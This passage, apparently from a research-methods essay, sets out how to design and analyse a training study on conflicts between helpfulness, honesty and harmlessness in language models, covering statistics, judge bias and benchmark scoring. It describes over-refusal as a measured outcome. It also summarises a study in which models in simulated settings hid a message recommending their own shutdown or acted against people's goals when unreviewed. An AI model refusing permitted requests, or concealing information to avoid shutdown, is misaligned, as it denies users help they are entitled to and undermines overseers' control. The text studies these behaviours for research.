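$$y_r = \alpha_{b} + \sum_j (\beta_j + \gamma_j C_b)\,x_{jr} + \sum_{j<k} \delta_{jk}\,x_{jr}x_{kr} + \varepsilon_r$$

$y_r$ is the score of run $r$, and $x_{jr}$ is $+\tfrac12$ if the weight on aim $j$ is high and $-\tfrac12$ if it is low. The intercept $\alpha_b$ accounts for everything that copies of one base model share. $C_b$ is base capability, scaled to −1, 0 and +1 for three evenly spaced models. $\beta_j$ is then the average effect of raising weight $j$, and $\gamma_j$ is how much that effect changes with each step up in capability.

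The $\delta$ terms show whether the effect of one weight depends on another. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (2025) reports that helpfulness training improved all three aims, while honesty training and harmlessness training weakened each other. The $\delta$ terms matter here because training for one aim at a time cannot show whether a developer who trains hard for both honesty and harmlessness would still see that conflict.

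The design is efficient because every run contributes to every estimate. Suppose scores vary with a standard deviation of 3 points across runs that differ only in their seed. Each average effect compares 36 runs with 36 others, so its standard error is $3\sqrt{2/36}$, or 0.7 points, and the study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 2 points. To have the same chance of detecting that an effect changes with capability, the effect would have to differ by nearly 5 points between the smallest and largest models.

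Six of the effects are effects of one aim on another. If all six were zero and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the usual 5% threshold would be about 26%. The researchers should therefore name their main comparison before training starts, or use a stricter threshold.

### Which results would show a conflict

The table gives three possible sets of results for the effect of the harmlessness weight on helpfulness, in points.

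| Pattern | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model | $\beta$ | $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict persists | −6 | −6 | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Conflict shrinks | −9 | −6 | −3 | −6 | +3 |
| Conflict vanishes | −8 | −4 | 0 | −4 | +4 |

The study could show that a conflict has vanished only if the estimate for the largest model is close to zero and precise. With 24 runs on that model, the 95% interval would extend about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate, so the study could rule out a loss of 5 points but not a loss of 1.

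The causal claim also requires that the harmlessness weight made the models more harmless, and the size of that gain matters. Suppose the weight raises harmlessness by 15 points in the smallest model and by 5 in the largest, perhaps because the largest was nearly harmless to begin with. If helpfulness fell by 9 and 3 points respectively, the conflict would look weaker in the largest model, although both models lost 0.6 points of helpfulness for every point of harmlessness gained. Researchers should report this ratio next to the regression.

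A negative effect may come from the training method, because a crude method such as DirectRefusal can produce a conflict by itself. Even if the best known method shows a loss, a better one may exist that avoids it. A result near zero is stronger evidence, because a single method that avoids the loss shows that the loss is avoidable, at least between the two weights tested.

### Scoring answers

The tests should use matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, which look alike but deserve different treatment. For each answer, the researchers should record which of four things happened:

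| Outcome | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Correct, though it may be unhelpfully brief | Over-refusal |
| Failed attempt | No harm done, but only through incompetence | Unhelpful, but not overcautious |
| Safe help | General advice without the dangerous details | What the user wanted |
| Harmful help | Harmful compliance | Damage through carelessness |

A single pass rate would combine these outcomes, as the AgentHarm score in *Safety, or Just Capability?* combines refusals with failed attempts. In tests with tools, a simulated user should also answer the agent's questions, so that asking for a missing detail does not end the task.

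Existing benchmarks rarely record this much. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of answers that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish harms by severity, and only 14 of those justify the distinction in a principled way. About 81% test only for known, predefined risks, and 68% use isolated exchanges of one question and one answer. A study built from these tests could show a conflict between helpfulness and refusing familiar dangerous prompts, but such refusals are a narrow part of harmlessness.

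Yu and colleagues also propose weighting each kind of harm by how often people ask for it:

$$\text{estimated exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, but requests for sexual content are over a hundred times as common in the paper's chat records. By the formula, the model would answer about one self-harm request and 900 requests for sexual content in every 100,000 requests. (The paper's table gives 120 for sexual content, which doesn't match the rates beside it.) Weighting by frequency matters for a training study because a copy that improves only on rare requests may gain many benchmark points but change little in use. However, the formula treats every answer as an exposure to harm, including safe help, so the study should count only harmful answers. It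 should also use the same request frequencies for every copy.

The researchers can score honesty as MASK does and publish all three shares, but they should ask each trained copy the belief questions, since training can change its beliefs. A cautious copy may refuse a belief question on a sensitive subject, and MASK could then not record a lie. The researchers can avoid this problem by comparing the 24 copies of a base model only on propositions where all of them hold a stable belief, though this leaves out some sensitive subjects.

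Helpfulness tests should include both ordinary requests and requests that expose answers that only look good. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, different reward models did better on each kind, so the choice of test could reverse the sign of the estimated effect.

The study should measure general capability before and after training with several tests, including some of tool use and long reasoning. The scores from before training give $C_b$. The study should analyze the later scores as an outcome in a separate regression. It should not control for them in the other regressions, because capability after training is a mediator, and adjusting for a mediator requires assumptions that the design cannot guarantee.

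### Choosing the judges

Language models will have to judge most of the answers, and they tend to favour answers from their own family. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had judges from four model families choose between answers from the same families, in 9,312 judgments. No judge rated its own answers. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three, a difference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

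The comparison has to hold the answers fixed and vary the judge. When the answers were held fixed, the Qwen and Yi judges both favoured their own family by 7.6 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families makes the Qwen judge seem to have a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge none, because Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

In the 72-run experiment, a judge's constant bias toward one model family would cancel out, since all copies of a base model belong to the same family. But the bias may not stay constant. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could better predict the wording of same-family answers, and that adjusting for this reduced the measured family preference by 61%. They do not claim that familiarity causes the preference. If it does, harmlessness training that changes a copy's style could lower its helpfulness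 score even when its answers are just as useful. The judges should therefore come from developers who made neither the base models nor the training examples. They should also see each pair of answers in both orders, because swapping the order reversed 55.4% of the verdicts in that study.

A large panel is no substitute for good judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority of 100 people. The judges often made the same mistakes. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, their votes carry as much information as

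$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}$$

independent votes. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, that is 2.2 votes. Three judges with the same correlation would already provide 1.7. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about 9% of the time. A study would probably do better to use three judges and spend the savings on people who check a random sample of answers from every combination of weights.

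Yu and colleagues recommend recording the exact version of every judge, instruction and random seed. If the judge changed partway through the project and the researchers scored the high-weight copies last, the change could look like an effect of training. Scoring all answers together at the end, in random order, removes that risk.

### Randomising the tests as well

Even with careful scoring, a difference between two copies may depend on how the researchers set up the test. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to deal with this. The team, working mostly at the UK AI Security Institute, built 11 simulated settings in which a model could do something people would object to, such as hide a message recommending its shutdown. They varied 12 features of these settings, including whether the model had a stated goal, whether that goal conflicted with people's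 goals, whether someone would review its actions, and even the date.

For each of 628,653 samples from 23 models, a computer drew the value of each feature at random and independently of the others. Any systematic difference between, say, reviewed and unreviewed actions must then come from the review or from chance. The researchers estimated the effects with a logistic regression:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_{M,E} + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

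Here $p$ is the probability of unwanted behaviour, $F_1$ to $F_{12}$ are the features, and $b_{M,E}$ is a separate intercept for each model in each setting, which serves the same purpose as the base-model intercept in the training experiment. Stated goals, conflicts between goals, and instructions about acting independently had some of the largest effects. In 92% of the cases where a stated goal or a goal conflict made a clear difference, it increased unwanted behaviour.

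This randomisation supports causal claims about the tests but not about training, because Järviniemi and colleagues did not control how the 23 models were trained. They are therefore less confident about trends with capability than about effects on individual models. For instance, adding irrelevant material to the settings increased unwanted behaviour in Anthropic's models, reduced it in Meta's and hardly affected Google's, so the pattern was better described as a difference between developers than as a trend with capability.

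A study that randomised both the harmlessness weight and the test features would give each of the 72 copies the same random mixture of test features. The researchers could then check whether raising the harmlessness weight reduces helpfulness as much when the instructions encourage independence as when they call for caution. If helpfulness falls under only one kind of instruction, a developer may be able to avoid the loss by changing the instructions, without retraining.

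The researchers at first saw almost no unwanted behaviour and had to revise the settings to produce some. They tried their revisions on randomly chosen features and models. If they had instead tuned a test until a threatened model misbehaved, removing the threat would probably have seemed to help merely because the original result was partly luck. Researchers running a training study could take the same precaution by developing the prompts on copies drawn from all eight combinations, or on spare copies left out of the analysis.

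They also measured changes in odds instead of percentage points. A rise from 1% to 2% and one from 33% to 50% both roughly double the odds, but the second is 17 times as large in percentage points. Odds suit harmful compliance because it is often rare. For over-refusal, I would report percentage points too, because users care how often they are refused.

Researchers still need to read the transcripts. Goal conflict had an especially large effect on the Claude 4.5 models in a setting where a user asked them to send an urgent email about buying computer chips. The models often did not send it, which counted as unwanted behaviour, but many had stopped to ask the user for clarification. Järviniemi and colleagues think the explanation may be benign.

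### When the training is unaffordable

Researchers who cannot train 72 models can still learn something from models that others have trained. Ideally, they would collect every serious checkpoint a developer produced at a comparable stage, released or not, because release decisions can create or hide a correlation. They would also record how much training each checkpoint received for each aim. The regression would then resemble the experimental one, with effects for model family and release date and an adjustment for base capability, and should again omit final capability.

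Open models offer the closest thing to such a collection. Jin and colleagues identified the base model for 3,360 of the 4,576 models on a leaderboard. They had to trace the ancestry themselves because the leaderboard often lists an already fine-tuned model as the base. Comparing hundreds of descendants of one base model holds base capability constant, but the descendants may still differ in hidden causes such as better training data.

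A sensitivity analysis asks how strong such a hidden cause would have to be to explain the result. In a linear regression, an unmeasured cause $U$ changes the estimated effect by

$$\text{bias} = u \times \Delta$$

where $u$ is how many points of helpfulness each unit of $U$ adds, and $\Delta$ is how much more of it the heavily safety-trained models have, after the adjustments. Suppose the estimate is a loss of 4 points. If leaving out release date, the strongest measured cause, changes the estimate by only 1 point, a hidden cause would need four times that influence to explain the whole loss. That would be reassuring, though no calculation can prove that no such cause exists.

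Often the training records are missing too, and researchers can study only the partial correlation between two aims at equal base capability. By the same reasoning, a partial correlation of −0.30 could arise from a hidden cause that correlates at about 0.55 with one aim and −0.55 with the other.

### How many models a correlation needs

Fisher's transformation turns a correlation into a quantity that is close to normally distributed:

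$$z(r) = \tfrac12 \ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n - 3 - q}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of independent models and $q$ the number of variables held constant. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation at the usual 5% level, $z(r)$ must be 2.80 standard errors from zero, the sum of 1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80%. Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{2.80}{z(r)}\right)^2 + 3 + q$$

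For a partial correlation of 0.30 with only capability held constant, $z$ is 0.310 and $n$ is about 86. The table gives other cases, and the numbers are the same for negative correlations.

| True partial correlation | Independent models needed |
|---|---|
| 0.10 | 784 |
| 0.20 | 195 |
| 0.30 | 86 |
| 0.50 | 30 |

Most of the studies described earlier had between 18 and 32 models, so they could reliably detect only strong relations.

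These numbers are also valid only if the models are independent, and related models are not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models by the same developer, with the same architecture or of similar size were more likely to give the same wrong answer. Two related Llama models gave the same answer to 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Related models are likely to have similar harmlessness scores too, because they share training data and safety policies, although shared errors on exam questions don't prove this.

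Kohli's formula needs a small change to apply here. It describes how much information several votes contain, whereas the uncertainty of a correlation grows only if relatives resemble each other on both scores. For families of $m$ models each, when the two aims are in fact unrelated, the effective number of models is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho_h\rho_s}$$

where $\rho_h$ and $\rho_s$ are the correlations between relatives in helpfulness and harmlessness after adjusting for capability. If both are 0.6, then 100 models from 20 families of five provide as much information as 41 independent ones. They can reliably detect a correlation of about 0.43, not the 0.28 that 100 independent models could. If relatives were identical on both scores, only the number of families would count.

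Subtracting family averages removes the resemblance between models in the same family. With 100 models in 20 families, this uses up as much information as 19 models provide. The remaining data could be used to detect a correlation of about 0.31, provided that models in the same family have nothing else in common. But this is the correlation within families, so a study of the relation between developers' policies still needs many developers.

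### Cost and the largest models

The experiment is practical with small models. Plaut needed about 20 GPU-hours per run for models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. At that rate, 72 runs would take 60 days on one GPU, or about four days on 16. A study that used several benchmarks or updated all the parameters would need more compute.

The largest base model uses most of the compute. If compute rises in proportion to model size and a 10-billion-parameter model takes 20 GPU-hours per run, then models with 2, 10 and 50 billion parameters would take about 3,000 GPU-hours in total, four fifths of them for the largest. Researchers could train that model on only four of the eight combinations: one for each aim with its weight high and the others low, and one with all three high. Each weight is still high in half of the runs, and the total falls to about 1,800 GPU-hours. But researchers could then no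 longer separate the effect of the harmlessness weight in the largest model from any interaction between the helpfulness and honesty weights. That is acceptable if the two smaller models show little interaction.

The results are much less certain to hold for the strongest models, because small and large models have responded differently to the same kind of training. A trend across three model sizes could still change in larger models. The researchers can at least test the trend by using the two smaller models' results to predict the largest model's result before training it. But with three seeds, the prediction would have a margin of about 5 points either way, so a correct prediction would only mildly support the trend.

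A developer of leading models could help by training one extra copy of a model with only the harmlessness weight changed, much as OpenAI did with its pair of models resembling o4-mini. If runs vary by 3 points, as assumed above, one pair of copies would need to differ by about 12 points for an 80% chance of detection, and four pairs would reduce that to 6. Most of the precision would still have to come from the smaller models, but the pair would show whether their results are badly wrong at the scale people use.
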